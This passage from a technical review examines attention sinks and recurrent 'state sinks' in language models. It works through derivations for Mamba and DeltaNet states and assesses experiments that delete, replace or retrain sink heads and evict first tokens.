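$$h_2 = e^{-a\Delta_2}\,\Delta_1 B_1 x_1 + \Delta_2 B_2 x_2$$

Each further token multiplies everything already in the state by another decay factor and adds a term of its own. Reading out the state with $C_l$ at token $l$ gives

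$$y_l = \sum_{j=1}^{l} w_{l,j}\, x_j, \qquad w_{l,j} = (C_l^{\top} B_j)\;\Delta_j\;\exp\Big(-a\sum_{k=j+1}^{l}\Delta_k\Big)$$

The weight $w_{l,j}$ acts as an attention weight. It is the product of the match between what token $l$ reads and what token $j$ wrote, the gate at token $j$, and the decay from every gate after $j$. Unlike attention weights, these weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) used this rewriting to compare the matrices of a small Mamba with those of a small Pythia transformer, and found that they looked similar.

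The formula also connects this measure with the gates. Suppose every match equals 1, $a = 1$, and the gate is 3 at the first token and 0.05 at each of the next 15. At the sixteenth token, the first token has a weight of $3e^{-0.75} \approx 1.42$ and the other fifteen have a combined weight of 0.54, so the first token holds 72% of the total. A large gate at BOS can therefore produce a first-token state sink. A large gate at a newline works against one because it greatly reduces the weight of earlier tokens. If one of the later tokens is a newline with a gate of 3, the first token's weight falls to about a twentieth of what it was. A unit with large gates at both BOS and newlines would score high on the gate measure but low on this one in any text with line breaks.

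### The attraction theorem

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, published by Trinh Nguyen and colleagues in November 2026, gives a theory of why the first token should dominate. It treats a model's depth as continuous time. Each token is a vector of length one that moves over the surface of a sphere as it passes through the layers, and earlier tokens pull on it according to the weights above:

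$$\frac{dx_l}{dt} = \sum_{j<l} w_{l,j}\,\big(x_j - (x_j\cdot x_l)\,x_l\big)$$

The bracketed term is the component of $x_j$ perpendicular to $x_l$, because a vector of fixed length can only change direction. The first token has no tokens before it, so its vector does not change.

Two tokens are enough to show the mechanism. Let $f = x_1 \cdot x_2$, which is 1 when the vectors coincide and −1 when they are opposite. Let $S$ be the matrix that combines the layer's write and read matrices, so that $g = x_2^{\top} S x_1$ is the match between the two tokens. Then

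$$\frac{df}{dt} = c\,g\,(1 - f^2)$$

where $c$ is positive and contains the gate and the decay. If $g$ starts positive, it stays positive, and $f$ climbs to 1. If $g$ starts negative, the second token moves to the point opposite the first. The proof then adds tokens one at a time. A later token could in principle come to rest where its match with the first is zero, but this balance is unstable, like a pencil on its tip, and almost no starting position leads there.

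The resulting theorem requires $S$ to be symmetric and $x_1^{\top} S x_1$ to be positive. Under these conditions, every token converges exponentially fast to $x_1$ or $-x_1$ from almost every starting position.

The theorem's other assumptions are restrictive. All channels must share one gate and one decay, unlike in Mamba-1. Every layer must have the same parameters or, in a second version of the theorem, parameters that converge exponentially fast to fixed values. The equations leave out Mamba's short convolution and the projections around the recurrence. When Nguyen and colleagues simulated the system with random parameters and separate gates, the first token moved as well. In 94 of 100 runs, its vector ended with a single nonzero entry.

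The theorem describes something close to rank collapse. The Mamba theory proposes that this collapse explains the sink, whereas Barbero and colleagues think the attention sink helps prevent rank collapse.

### Does convergence produce a sink?

It does not follow from the theorem that the first token gets a large weight. Suppose the tokens have fully converged and all have the same vector. Then every match is the same and so is every gate, and the weights reduce to

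$$w_{l,j} = \text{constant} \times e^{-a\Delta(l-j)}$$

The weights shrink with distance, so the first token has the smallest. With $a\Delta = 0.1$ and 16 tokens, it gets 2.7% of the last token's total weight, less than half of an equal share. The first token could still stand out if the tokens converge to two opposite points, because the gates at the two points can differ. But this would require few other tokens to be at the same point as the first, which the theorem doesn't predict.

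The theorem is better read as describing influence that builds up over many layers. In the simplified model, the first token's vector determines the line on which every other token ends up, even if the first token's weight within any single layer is small. A first-token state sink, as defined by the weights, needs a further cause, such as a large gate at the first token followed by small gates at later tokens.

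The evidence for such a sink comes from Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pure Mamba language model. Nguyen and colleagues computed the token-to-token weights on 170 samples of 16 tokens each, using 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. They applied the sink score of Gu and colleagues to channels instead of heads, with the same threshold of 0.3. The share of channels with a sink rose steadily with depth. The first position also had the highest average score across the whole model.

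The threshold is less informative for Mamba than for a transformer. An attention head that gives 0.3 to the first token has only 0.7 left for the rest, but Mamba's weights have no fixed total, so 0.3 may be a large or small part of a channel's output. A score that rises with depth could partly reflect larger weights overall. The comparison between positions is stronger evidence, because a general increase in the weights would not by itself favour the first token. The published heat maps are harder to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues applied softmax to the weights before drawing them. With 16 tokens and equal weights, softmax would already give the first token an average of 0.21 and the last token 0.06. However, equal weights would produce the same map in every layer, so this effect alone doesn't explain why the concentration grows.

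The paper calls this result "the first observation of the attention sink phenomenon in state-space models". Jiang and Zhang had reported large gates at BOS five months earlier but had not computed token-to-token weights, so the claim holds for this measure but not for sinks in Mamba generally.

### A fixed direction in the state

Ma and colleagues, also writing in November 2026, looked at the contents of the state itself. In the recurrent layers of the hybrids they studied, each head's state is a matrix that stores values under keys. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a type of layer called Gated DeltaNet, with the update

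$$S_t = (I - \beta_t \kappa_t \kappa_t^{\top})\, g_t\, S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, \kappa_t v_t^{\top}$$

The decay $g_t$ shrinks the old state. The bracket removes part of what the state holds under the current key $\kappa_t$, and the last term writes the new value $v_t$ there with strength $\beta_t$. Reading the state with a query $q_t$ gives $S_t^{\top} q_t$. A Mamba-2 head works the same way without the bracket, with $\Delta_t$ as the write strength.

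Both updates have the form $S_t = \Phi_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t \kappa_t v_t^{\top}$, and this is all that the sink decomposition needs. Choose any fixed direction $\bar{v}$ and split every value into a part along it and a part at right angles to it, $v_t = \omega_t \bar{v} + \varepsilon_t$. Define

$$a_t = \frac{S_t \bar{v}}{\|\bar{v}\|^2}$$

and let $C_t$ be the rest of the state, so that $a_t \bar{v}^{\top}$ and $C_t$ add up to $S_t$.

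Multiplying the update on the right by $\bar{v}/\|\bar{v}\|^2$ removes $\varepsilon_t$ and leaves $a_t = \Phi_t a_{t-1} + \beta_t \omega_t \kappa_t$. Subtracting that part from the full update leaves $C_t = \Phi_t C_{t-1} + \beta_t \kappa_t \varepsilon_t^{\top}$. The state is thus the sum of two pieces that evolve separately under the head's own rule. It also follows from the definitions that $C_t \bar{v} = 0$, so the cross term between the pieces vanishes and their energies (the sums of their squared entries) add up:

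$$\|S_t\|^2 = \|a_t\|^2\,\|\bar{v}\|^2 + \|C_t\|^2$$

Ma and colleagues take $\bar{v}$ to be the head's average value over ordinary text. They call $a_t \bar{v}^{\top}$ the state sink and $C_t$ the content. The sink is a rank-one matrix, so all its rows are multiples of $\bar{v}^{\top}$.

The algebra holds for every direction, so it doesn't show that there is a sink. Whether there is one depends on how much of the energy lies along $\bar{v}$. In a head whose value vectors have 128 dimensions, a random direction would hold 1/128 of the energy on average, or about 0.8%.

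### Why the average value builds up

In this example, a head has a constant decay of 0.9, no bracket, a write strength of 1 and the same unit-length key at every token. Each value is a unit-length mean vector plus independent noise at right angles to it. The noise in each value has an average energy of one, equal to the mean's.

The mean and noise parts don't stay equal in the state. The mean parts all point the same way, so their lengths add. The sum $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$ tends to 10, which is an energy of 100. The noise parts point in unrelated directions, so only their energies add, and $1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + \dots$ tends to about 5.3. The sink therefore ends up with 95% of the energy.

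For a general decay $g$, the same sums give the sink a share of $(1+g)/2$. This is 75% with a decay of 0.5 and 99.5% with 0.99, so a head with a longer memory has a larger sink. The share depends just as much on the fixed key. If every token had a key at right angles to all the others, the mean parts would be stored in separate directions instead of adding together, and the share would stay at 50%. The bracket in Gated DeltaNet also limits the build-up. With a fixed key and a write strength of 0.5, it cuts the effective decay from 0.9 to 0.45, and the share falls to about 73%.

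### Five production hybrids

Ma and colleagues measured the states after 3,584-token prompts from the web. For each model, they report the sink's share of the energy in the median head and in all heads pooled.

| Model | Recurrent layer | Median head | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Gated DeltaNet | 75% | 69% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | Mamba-2 | 64% | 99.6% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super | Mamba-2 | 70% | 99.7% |
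| Kimi-Linear | Kimi Delta Attention | 34% | 82% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi Delta Attention | 24% | 86% |

(Kimi Delta Attention is a relative of Gated DeltaNet in which each coordinate of the key has its own decay.) The main result is the pooled range of 69–99.7%, but heads with very large states dominate it. If one head has an energy of 1,000 with 90% in the sink, and nine heads each have an energy of 10 with 24% in the sink, the pooled share is 85%. Something like this must happen in GLM-5.3-Flash, where the typical head has three quarters of its energy outside the sink. The shares hardly depend on the kind of text. They changed by at most five percentage points on the models' own answers to mathematics and coding questions.

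The build-up in the worked example matters more in some models than in others. In the median head of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the mean accounts for 81% of the energy of the individual values, so the sink's 75% share of the state involves no amplification. In Kimi-Linear and GLM-5.3-Flash, the mean accounts for 16% and 13% of the values' energy, and the sink's share of the state is about twice as large.

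The direction is a property of the head and hardly changes with the prompt. Ma and colleagues found the single direction that holds the most energy in each of Qwen's 1,728 recurrent heads, without assuming that it was the average value. In the median head, it holds 85% of the energy and lies close to the average value. The directions found with two unrelated prompts have a median cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical. If random tokens replace one of the prompts, the median is still 0.87, compared with 0.06 for random directions. The sink multiplies this direction by $a_t$, which does depend on the prompt, but replacing the whole sink with its average over other prompts barely affects predictions.

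### What the fixed direction does

Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention heads rescale their read-out to a standard length before passing it on. The read-out is the sum of a part $b$ from the sink and a part $r$ from the content, at right angles to each other, so the rescaled output is proportional to

$$\frac{b + r}{\sqrt{\|b\|^2 + \|r\|^2}}$$

A large $b$ shrinks the content's contribution. In the median head of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the sink's part is 2.3 times as long as the content's, which leaves the content with about 40% of the length it would have without the sink. Ma and colleagues compare this with softmax, where a sink's score enlarges the denominator and shrinks the weights on everything else.

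The recurrent sink partly resembles the attention sink. Gu and colleagues describe the attention sink as a kind of bias on the keys, which stores surplus attention and contributes little to the output. But the recurrent sink adds a vector to the output in a fixed direction, although the vector's sign can change with the query. This makes it closer to the broadcast sink of Fesser and colleagues than to a no-op.

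It is also not a sink on the first token, because every token adds to it and old tokens fade. Based on the heads' average decay, the median head of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a memory of about 17 tokens, so less than a hundred-thousandth of BOS's contribution would remain 200 tokens into a text. The 28% of heads with memories of more than 100 tokens could retain that contribution for longer, but even there it would be one among many.

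The large sink has a practical consequence for quantisation. Ma and colleagues stored the states in eight bits per number and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. The shift was 0.005–0.007 nats per token in the three models without Mamba-2 layers, but 0.049 and 0.075 in the two with them, which also have the highest pooled sink shares. Storing the sink and a simplified version of the content separately, again in eight bits, reduced those two figures to 0.014 and 0.016. Rounding a very large component together with small numbers may lose the information in the small ones. But the separate form is also rounded only once every 16 tokens instead of at every token, so the improvement can't be attributed to the sink alone.

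### Related findings in other recurrent models

The name "state sink" has a fourth use, in recommender systems. In *SinkRec*, Zhuang, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied Gated DeltaNet models that predict a user's next item from a history of more than a thousand items. They describe a "semantic state sink", in which repeated items come to dominate the state. In their example, the next item matches a user's early interest in food, but a recent run of travel items has more influence on the prediction.

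The update rule shows how this can happen. If an item with the same key and value recurs at every step, with decay 0.99 and write strength 0.5, the bracketed term in the rule keeps the state from storing more than one full copy, and the stored copy levels off at 0.99 of the value. An unrelated item written once, 200 steps earlier, has faded to 0.07 of its value. The dominant direction depends on what this user repeated, whereas the rank-one state sink has nearly the same direction for every prompt. Ma and colleagues note that their decomposition covers the case of a single repeated key.

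Their paper also cites a result closer to their own, from Wagh and Singh, who found in 2026 that the final states of a 130-million-parameter Mamba point in nearly the same direction for unrelated sentences. This suggests that a fixed direction also occurs outside large hybrids, though similar final states could have other causes.

Some models in RWKV, another family of recurrent language models, perform significantly worse when the special end-of-text token is left out at the start of the input. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) reports this effect on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The effect was strongest in the smallest RWKV-7 model, which has 0.1 billion parameters. The models had difficulty with passages whose answer was the first word and didn't appear again. The RWKV team infers that the model may struggle to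 remember whatever comes first. A small transformer, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was less sensitive to the missing token.

This seems to be the reverse of a first-token sink, because the first token leaves too weak a trace. The result is also consistent with a model that learned to expect an uninformative token at the start and handles that position differently, so that a real word placed there gets lost. We can't tell from the test scores which reading is right, because the comparison didn't include the gates or the state.

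### The four sinks compared

No unit or direction has yet been shown to be a sink by all three recurrent measures, and the studies have no model in common. The table lists these measures alongside the attention sink that Xiao and colleagues described in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023).

| | Quantity measured | Where it sits | What produces it | Dependence on the prompt |
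|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sink | Share of a head's attention that one token receives | At a position, usually the first token | Softmax weights must sum to one, and a head sometimes has nothing to copy | Small: it forms even on random tokens, but not on one token repeated throughout |
| Gate-based state sink | Rise in a unit's raw gate value at boundary tokens | In particular channels or heads, at BOS and newlines | Learned gating; why training favours it is unknown | None at BOS, where the gate is fixed; possible at newlines |
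| First-token state sink | Average weight of the first token in a channel's later outputs | At the first token, mostly in deep layers | Unsettled: convergence of the tokens is not enough, but a large first gate followed by small ones would be | Large gates later in the text would weaken it |
| Rank-one state sink | Share of the state's energy along the head's average value | In a direction of the state, at no particular token | Values with a common component, which the recurrence can accumulate | The direction hardly changes; the coefficient does |

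## Deletion experiments: removing sink heads from trained transformers

The most direct way to test whether a trained transformer needs its sink heads is to delete some and measure how well the model still performs. The results range from no visible change to near-total failure, depending on how many heads are deleted at once and what the test requires the model to do.

### One head at a time

Sok and colleagues score each head by how much attention it gives the BOS token on MMLU questions, then delete heads one at a time and measure MMLU accuracy again. They test Gemma-3-4B (272 heads), Llama-3.1-8B (1,024 heads) and Qwen3-4B (1,152 heads). In all three models, deleting a high-scoring head changes accuracy little. The effects of deleting low-scoring heads vary more and are sometimes clearly harmful, especially in Gemma, which has the fewest heads.

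Sok and colleagues define a BOS sink head as one with a high score whose deletion makes almost no difference, so it is partly true by definition that deleting sink heads does little. The link between a head's score and the effect of deleting it is more informative, but it is weaker in the early layers. In Gemma and Qwen, early heads have low scores and deleting one still does little, so a small effect isn't unique to sink heads. In Llama, early heads have fairly high scores, yet deleting one sometimes lowers accuracy.

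MMLU accuracy is also a coarse measure of a single head's effect. The test has 14,042 questions, so if deleting a head made the model miss 14 more of them, the score would fall by 0.1 percentage points, which would look like no change. If 140 heads each had this effect on a different 14 questions, deleting all of them would lower the score by about 14 points.

On other tests, deleting a single head can have a larger effect. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, deleted heads one by one from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes in video and sound as well as text. They tested whether sounds make the model report seeing things that aren't there, and whether images make it report hearing sounds that aren't there. Deleting a head with a sink score of 0.78 lowered accuracy on the first kind of question by 3.4%, while deleting one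 with a score of 0.76 raised it by 0.9%. These were effects from the two ends of the range, and among many deletions some will have large effects by chance, so the true differences are probably smaller. Still, the results suggest that a high sink score alone doesn't make a head removable.

### Many heads at once

To shrink a model, Sok and colleagues delete the highest-scoring heads all at once, leaving the first and last layers intact. They don't rescale or retrain the rest of the model. The table compares each model before and after the deletion.

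| Model | Heads deleted | Average of eight multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 → 0.641 | 0.392 → 0.263 | 10.21 → 11.27 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 25% | 0.648 → 0.624 | – | 10.21 → 16.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | 0.673 → 0.669 | 0.491 → 0.445 | 7.71 → 11.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 → 0.631 | – | 7.71 → 20.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 → 0.643 | 0.861 → 0.317 | 17.31 → 19.87 |
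| Qwen3-4B | 25% | 0.649 → 0.602 | – | 17.31 → 34.87 |

Deleting the first 12.5% of heads barely lowers the multiple-choice average in any of the three models. But the same deletion lowers Qwen3-4B's score by nearly two thirds on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model has to work out in writing.

Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on whether the right option gets a higher probability than the others. Suppose a deletion lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.4, and the next-best option has 0.2. The model still answers correctly, although its loss on that answer has risen by 0.41 nats. Llama's results at 12.5% look similar. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the rise from 7.71 to 11.25 means the loss increased by 0.38 nats, while average accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

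In a written solution, by contrast, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. If a solution has a hundred independent steps, a fall in accuracy per step from 99.85% to 98.9% is enough to produce Qwen's collapse on GSM8K. That fall would barely change the score on a single-step test. The source of the sink scores may also matter, because they came from MMLU, and a head that does little on exam questions could be active during arithmetic. Neither explanation accounts for the differences between models. The larger Gemma-3-12B also started with a high GSM8K score, 0.715, and kept 93% of it after losing 12.5% of its heads.

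The choice of measure affects which heads look most expendable, and judging by perplexity rather than multiple-choice scores would spare many heads. Sok and colleagues compare their rule with Wanda-SP, a pruning method that scores parts of a network by the size of their weights and inputs and removes the lowest-scoring parts. With 25% of Llama pruned, Wanda-SP gives a much better perplexity (10.75 against 20.55) but a worse multiple-choice average (0.572 against 0.631).

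The number of heads deleted matters for two reasons. First, deleting more heads means going further down the ranking, to heads with lower sink scores, which are more likely to be doing something useful. Second, small changes add up: if a hundred heads each add a similar small vector to the residual stream, deleting them all shifts the stream a hundred times as far as deleting one. In Llama, deleting the first eighth of the heads raises the loss by 0.38 nats, and deleting the second eighth raises it by another 0.60.

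Sok and colleagues also made a far larger deletion in Gemma-3-4B, removing 23 of the 34 attention layers in order of their average sink score. Perplexity rose above two million, and the multiple-choice average fell to 0.331, close to guessing. Removing whole layers deletes active heads along with inactive ones, so the result provides little evidence about sink heads in particular. It does rule out the idea that attention is mostly dispensable in a model with many sinks.

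None of the group deletion experiments included a random set of heads for comparison. They show that the sink score is often better than competing scores for choosing which heads to prune, but not that sink heads as a group matter less than typical heads. Jiang and Zhang's Pythia ablations did compare sink heads with random sets of the same size, and the sink heads mattered more for prediction loss.

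### Attention weight or output size

Attention on BOS is an indirect sign that a head is inactive, because only the head's output reaches the rest of the model. For example, one head might give 95% of its attention to a BOS token with value zero and the rest to a token whose value has norm 20. Its output then has norm 1. A second head might give half its attention to a BOS token with value zero and the rest to tokens whose values have norms of at most 0.5, so its output has norm at most 0.25. Ranking by attention on BOS would make the first head look less active, although its output is at least four times as large.

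Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve ways to score inactivity. Six are basic measures:

- the average attention on the first token
- the entropy of the attention weights, which is low if a few tokens receive nearly everything
- the norm of the first token's value vector
- the average norm of all the value vectors
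- the norm of the head's output at the last token
- the average norm of its output over all tokens

The other six divide each of these by its average over the heads in the same layer, since typical sizes differ greatly between layers. For the average output norm, the relative score of head $h$ in a layer of $H$ heads is

$$r_h = \frac{N_h}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} N_i}, \qquad N_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|o_t^{(h)}\big\|$$

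and the head counts as inactive if $r_h$ is below a chosen threshold.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues then used each score to choose which heads to zero, and chose again for every input. A head could be off for one question and on for the next, whereas Sok and colleagues delete the same heads throughout. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. On average, they could zero 12.2% of a model's heads and stay within 1% of its original MMLU accuracy. When they chose heads by attention to the first token, they could zero only 4.6%.

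That comparison favors the alternatives because it sets the best of eleven scores for each model against a single score. A fairer comparison exists for three of the models, where the relative output norm alone reached 8.6% and first-token attention reached 2.6%. However, first-token attention did slightly better than output norm in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B.

The gap is widest in OLMo-2. In the instruction-tuned version, first-token attention selects 1.5% of heads for zeroing, while the best alternative, the relative output norm, selects 19.5%. OLMo-2 models tend to have a second sink later in the text, which a first-token measure misses. To label 15% of this model's heads inactive on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold for first-token attention to 0.077. Gu and colleagues required 0.3 to count a head as having a sink, so most of the heads selected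 at 0.077 were probably not sink heads in the usual sense.

Strong sinks and weak outputs can also occur in different heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used each of several scores to select about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The heads selected by first-token attention made up less than 19% of those selected by any other score, except the layer-relative version of first-token attention. Chance would give an overlap of about 10%. Most heads in Llama models have a sink, so the top tenth by first-token attention are only the most extreme cases, and many of the others may also have weak outputs.

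Llama-3.1-8B is the one model that both groups tested. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ranked its heads by first-token attention, they could zero 8.6% of them within their 1% limit. When Sok and colleagues permanently deleted 12.5% of the heads, MMLU accuracy fell 1.9 percentage points, from 0.653 to 0.634. The two results agree well, given the different methods. Output norm is less useful for making a model faster, because a head's output must be computed before it can be measured.

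### Heads that rest on some texts and work on others

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea that the same head can be dormant on one input and active on another. The paper calls a head dormant at a token if it attends mainly to BOS and adds almost nothing to the residual stream, and active if it attends to relevant tokens and changes the prediction.

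They first showed this in a one-layer transformer with a single head, trained on artificial text in which most characters depend only on the character before them, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. But after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" or a space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger. Zeroing the attention head left the ordinary predictions intact but made the copying worse than random guessing. Zeroing the feed-forward layer ruined the ordinary predictions, while copying stayed much better than chance. The head attended to BOS at ordinary characters because its output wasn't needed there. It would have seemed entirely removable in a test that left out the three triggers.

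Guo and colleagues then tested the head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on code. When they set its value vectors to zero, the loss hardly changed on Wikipedia but rose clearly on code from GitHub. Another head in the same layer is more dormant on code than on Wikipedia, though they could not explain as clearly what activates it. A third head switches between dormant and active with no obvious difference between the two kinds of text.

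A head of this kind can look removable because the test contains little of the text it helps predict. If it lowers loss by 0.2 nats per token on code and has no effect elsewhere, and code makes up 5% of the test, deleting it raises average loss by only 0.01 nats per token. In a programming assistant, the same deletion would raise loss by the full 0.2 nats per token on most of the model's work.

The share of removable heads also varies by benchmark. Within the same 1% limit, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero 21% of heads on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 14% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The location of the apparently idle heads can vary too. In the instruction-tuned OLMo-2, the heads identified by first-token attention were mainly in late layers on MMLU, with a peak of over 60% of heads in one layer, but many were in early layers on PIQA. The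 relative output norm gave more consistent results across the three benchmarks, which is another reason to prefer it.

All of these benchmarks need only one pass through the model per answer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test longer generated text, and warn that zeroing one wrongly chosen head could ruin everything the model writes afterwards. Qwen's fall on GSM8K would be expected if some of the deleted heads were active only while the model worked through a problem.

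### Retraining collapsed heads

If sink heads do little, they could be capacity that a model might put to better use. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, tried this on BLOOM, a family of multilingual language models. In four BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, 31–44% of heads gave more than half of their attention to the first token. Most heads gave it either very little attention or more than 80%, so few were near that threshold. Schallon calls the sink heads "dormant, not redundant" and argues that pruning throws away capacity that retraining could recover.

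BLOOM tracks the order of words with ALiBi, a method that Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, introduced. It subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance:

$$\text{score}_{t,j} = q_t \cdot k_j - m_h\,(t-j)$$

The slope $m_h$ is fixed for each head before training. With 16 heads per layer, it ranges from 0.71 in the first head to 0.004 in the last. Most of the collapsed heads have slopes in the upper half of this range, and Schallon attributes the collapse to steep penalties on distant tokens.

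This explanation has the slopes the wrong way round. The upper heads have the gentlest slopes, as Schallon's list of values shows, and BOS gets the largest penalty because it is the most distant token. At a distance of 500 tokens, the penalty is about 354 in the first head and 2 in the last, so BOS needs a pre-penalty score higher by about that much to match a nearby token. A more likely explanation is that BLOOM forms BOS sinks in the heads that can attend to BOS, much as other transformers do in most of their heads. If so, the pattern isn't a problem specific to ALiBi.

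To repair collapsed heads, Schallon replaces their query, key and value weights with random ones, sets their output weights to zero so that they can't disturb the rest of the model at first, freezes all other parameters, and trains the reset heads. Training the collapsed heads without resetting them recovered none in 15 passes through the data. Resetting and training them raised the number of heads that Schallon classes as healthy from 242 to 379 out of 384 in a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters.

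This shows that the positions those heads occupied can support other attention patterns, but it is less clear that the model benefited from them. Perplexity fell from 16.99 to 15.10 on the training text, a small collection that Schallon had put together for another purpose. It rose from 21.45 to 28.76 on twelve short passages outside that collection, including code, French and German, and from 32.42 to 74.11 on general web text. A second version, trained on web text instead, improved from 32.42 to 29.30 on other texts from the same source but also got worse on the twelve passages.

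Schallon takes this as a sign of specialisation, which is plausible, since further training on a narrow collection usually has that effect. But this weakens the claim about recovered capacity, because if the gains come from adapting to the training text, retraining other parameters might have produced them too. One of Schallon's own experiments is some evidence for this. Resetting 18 more heads, 14 of them healthy, briefly lowered training perplexity to 12.70, well below the 15.13 that followed the first round of repairs on collapsed heads alone. Perplexity then rose above the original model's level after about one pass through the data. No experiment reset the same number of healthy heads while leaving the collapsed ones alone, so we can't tell whether collapsed heads are an especially good place to add something new.

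Some of the damage may also come from resetting heads that were useful. Schallon classified heads by their attention on a diagnostic prompt and reports that the classification hardly depends on the choice of prompt. But a head that attends to BOS on average can still do useful work at a few tokens, like the copying head in the artificial task. Resetting such a head erases that function, and training on a narrow set of texts may never restore it.

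This is compatible with Sok and colleagues' finding that many sink heads are removable. A head that contributes little now may still be able to learn something else. Showing that it was wasted would require evidence that the model would have predicted better if the head had learned something else from the start.

### Idle, or covered by other heads

If deleting a head doesn't change accuracy, the head may have been idle, or other heads may have made up for its loss. A high sink score suggests that the head was idle but doesn't prove it, because the head could still add a useful vector with the small share of attention that doesn't go to BOS.

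Output norm is better evidence. If a head's output is near zero at every token, deleting it leaves almost nothing for other heads to replace. But the heads in these experiments often had larger outputs. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the threshold at 0.457 to label 15% of heads inactive on MMLU in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2, so a head could qualify with an output nearly half the average size for its layer. They could zero more than 15% of the heads in that model within their limit. Some of those heads were clearly adding something to the residual stream. Either the later layers didn't use it, or they could get the same information from elsewhere.

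Deleting many heads together also leaves it unclear whether the heads have backups. Llama's loss rises faster as the deletions continue, as it would if the first heads had backups that later deletions removed. But the heads deleted later also have lower sink scores and may simply be more important themselves. Gong and colleagues propose looking for backups by deleting one set of heads and then testing the others again, which could help distinguish between these explanations.

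## Substitution experiments: putting something else in the sink's place

Deleting a sink can do damage even if the sink carries no information about the text. Substitution tests for this by replacing the sink with another token, an average, or a value from a different text. If the replacement works nearly as well as the original, the model depends on having something in that place, but it doesn't have to be specific to the text.

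Researchers have tried replacing the sink token, single numbers inside its vector, its value in each head, and the sink in a recurrent state. These experiments leave the attention heads in place, so they test the sink, not the heads that attend to it.

### Evicting the first tokens

In a long conversation, a model can save memory by keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao and colleagues showed that this fails once the first tokens are dropped. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 in memory, but 5,158 with only the latest 1,024. When they replaced the original first four tokens with newline tokens, perplexity was 5.60. Dropping the first four tokens thus raised the loss by 6.86 nats per token, while replacing them with newlines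 raised it by 0.04.

Most of the damage probably comes from losing the sink's damping effect. Without the sink, the output of a head that gave it 95% of its attention becomes 20 times as large, and this happens in many heads at once. Deleting such a head only reduces an already small output to zero. This is why a model can still work after losing many of its sink heads, as Sok and colleagues found, but can fail completely without the sink token.

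Newlines are an easy test of substitution, because some models form sinks on newlines anyway. A slower method that Xiao and colleagues used for comparison is a harder test. It processes the whole window from scratch for every new token, and the predictions stay good. The oldest token in the window is now the first one the model reads, so a sink can probably form on whatever word is there. After plain eviction, the remaining tokens can't become sinks in this way, because the model computed their keys and values while another token was first.

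Eviction raises perplexity much more in some models than in others. The perplexities below come from 400,000 tokens of books, with a window of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

| Model | Recent tokens only | First token kept | First four kept | Cost of evicting all four (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 | 5.86 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 | 3.42 |
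| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 0.58 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 0.39 |

Pythia and Falcon get clearly worse but don't collapse. Llama-2-7B is also unusual in needing more than one of its first tokens. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because its developers added the start token before cutting the training text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary word and the model learned to spread the sink over several positions.

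Their experiments with their own small models suggest that training determines how much a model depends on one token. They trained two 160-million-parameter models, one in the ordinary way and one with a learnable placeholder token at the start of every sample. Evicting the first tokens raised perplexity from 18.05 to 27.87 in the ordinary model (0.43 nats). Evicting the placeholder in the other model raised it from 18.01 to 1,235 (4.23 nats). Barbero and colleagues saw a similarly large loss when they removed BOS from small models trained with it always first. Models trained with a sink token always in place seem to learn no alternative to it.

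Masking sinks does much less harm in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Rulli and colleagues reported in 2025 that these models also form attention sinks, but that masking the sinks lowers performance only a little. The sinks can move to other positions during generation, so the heads may depend less on any one of them.

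### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

A few of the sink token's numbers in the residual stream are enormous. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a number that exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 numbers at a given layer, and at most four of them are massive. They are in two fixed coordinates of the first token and of the first full stop or newline. They appear suddenly at the second layer and stay almost constant until the thirtieth. LLaMA2-13B has only two, both at the first token, whatever that token is.

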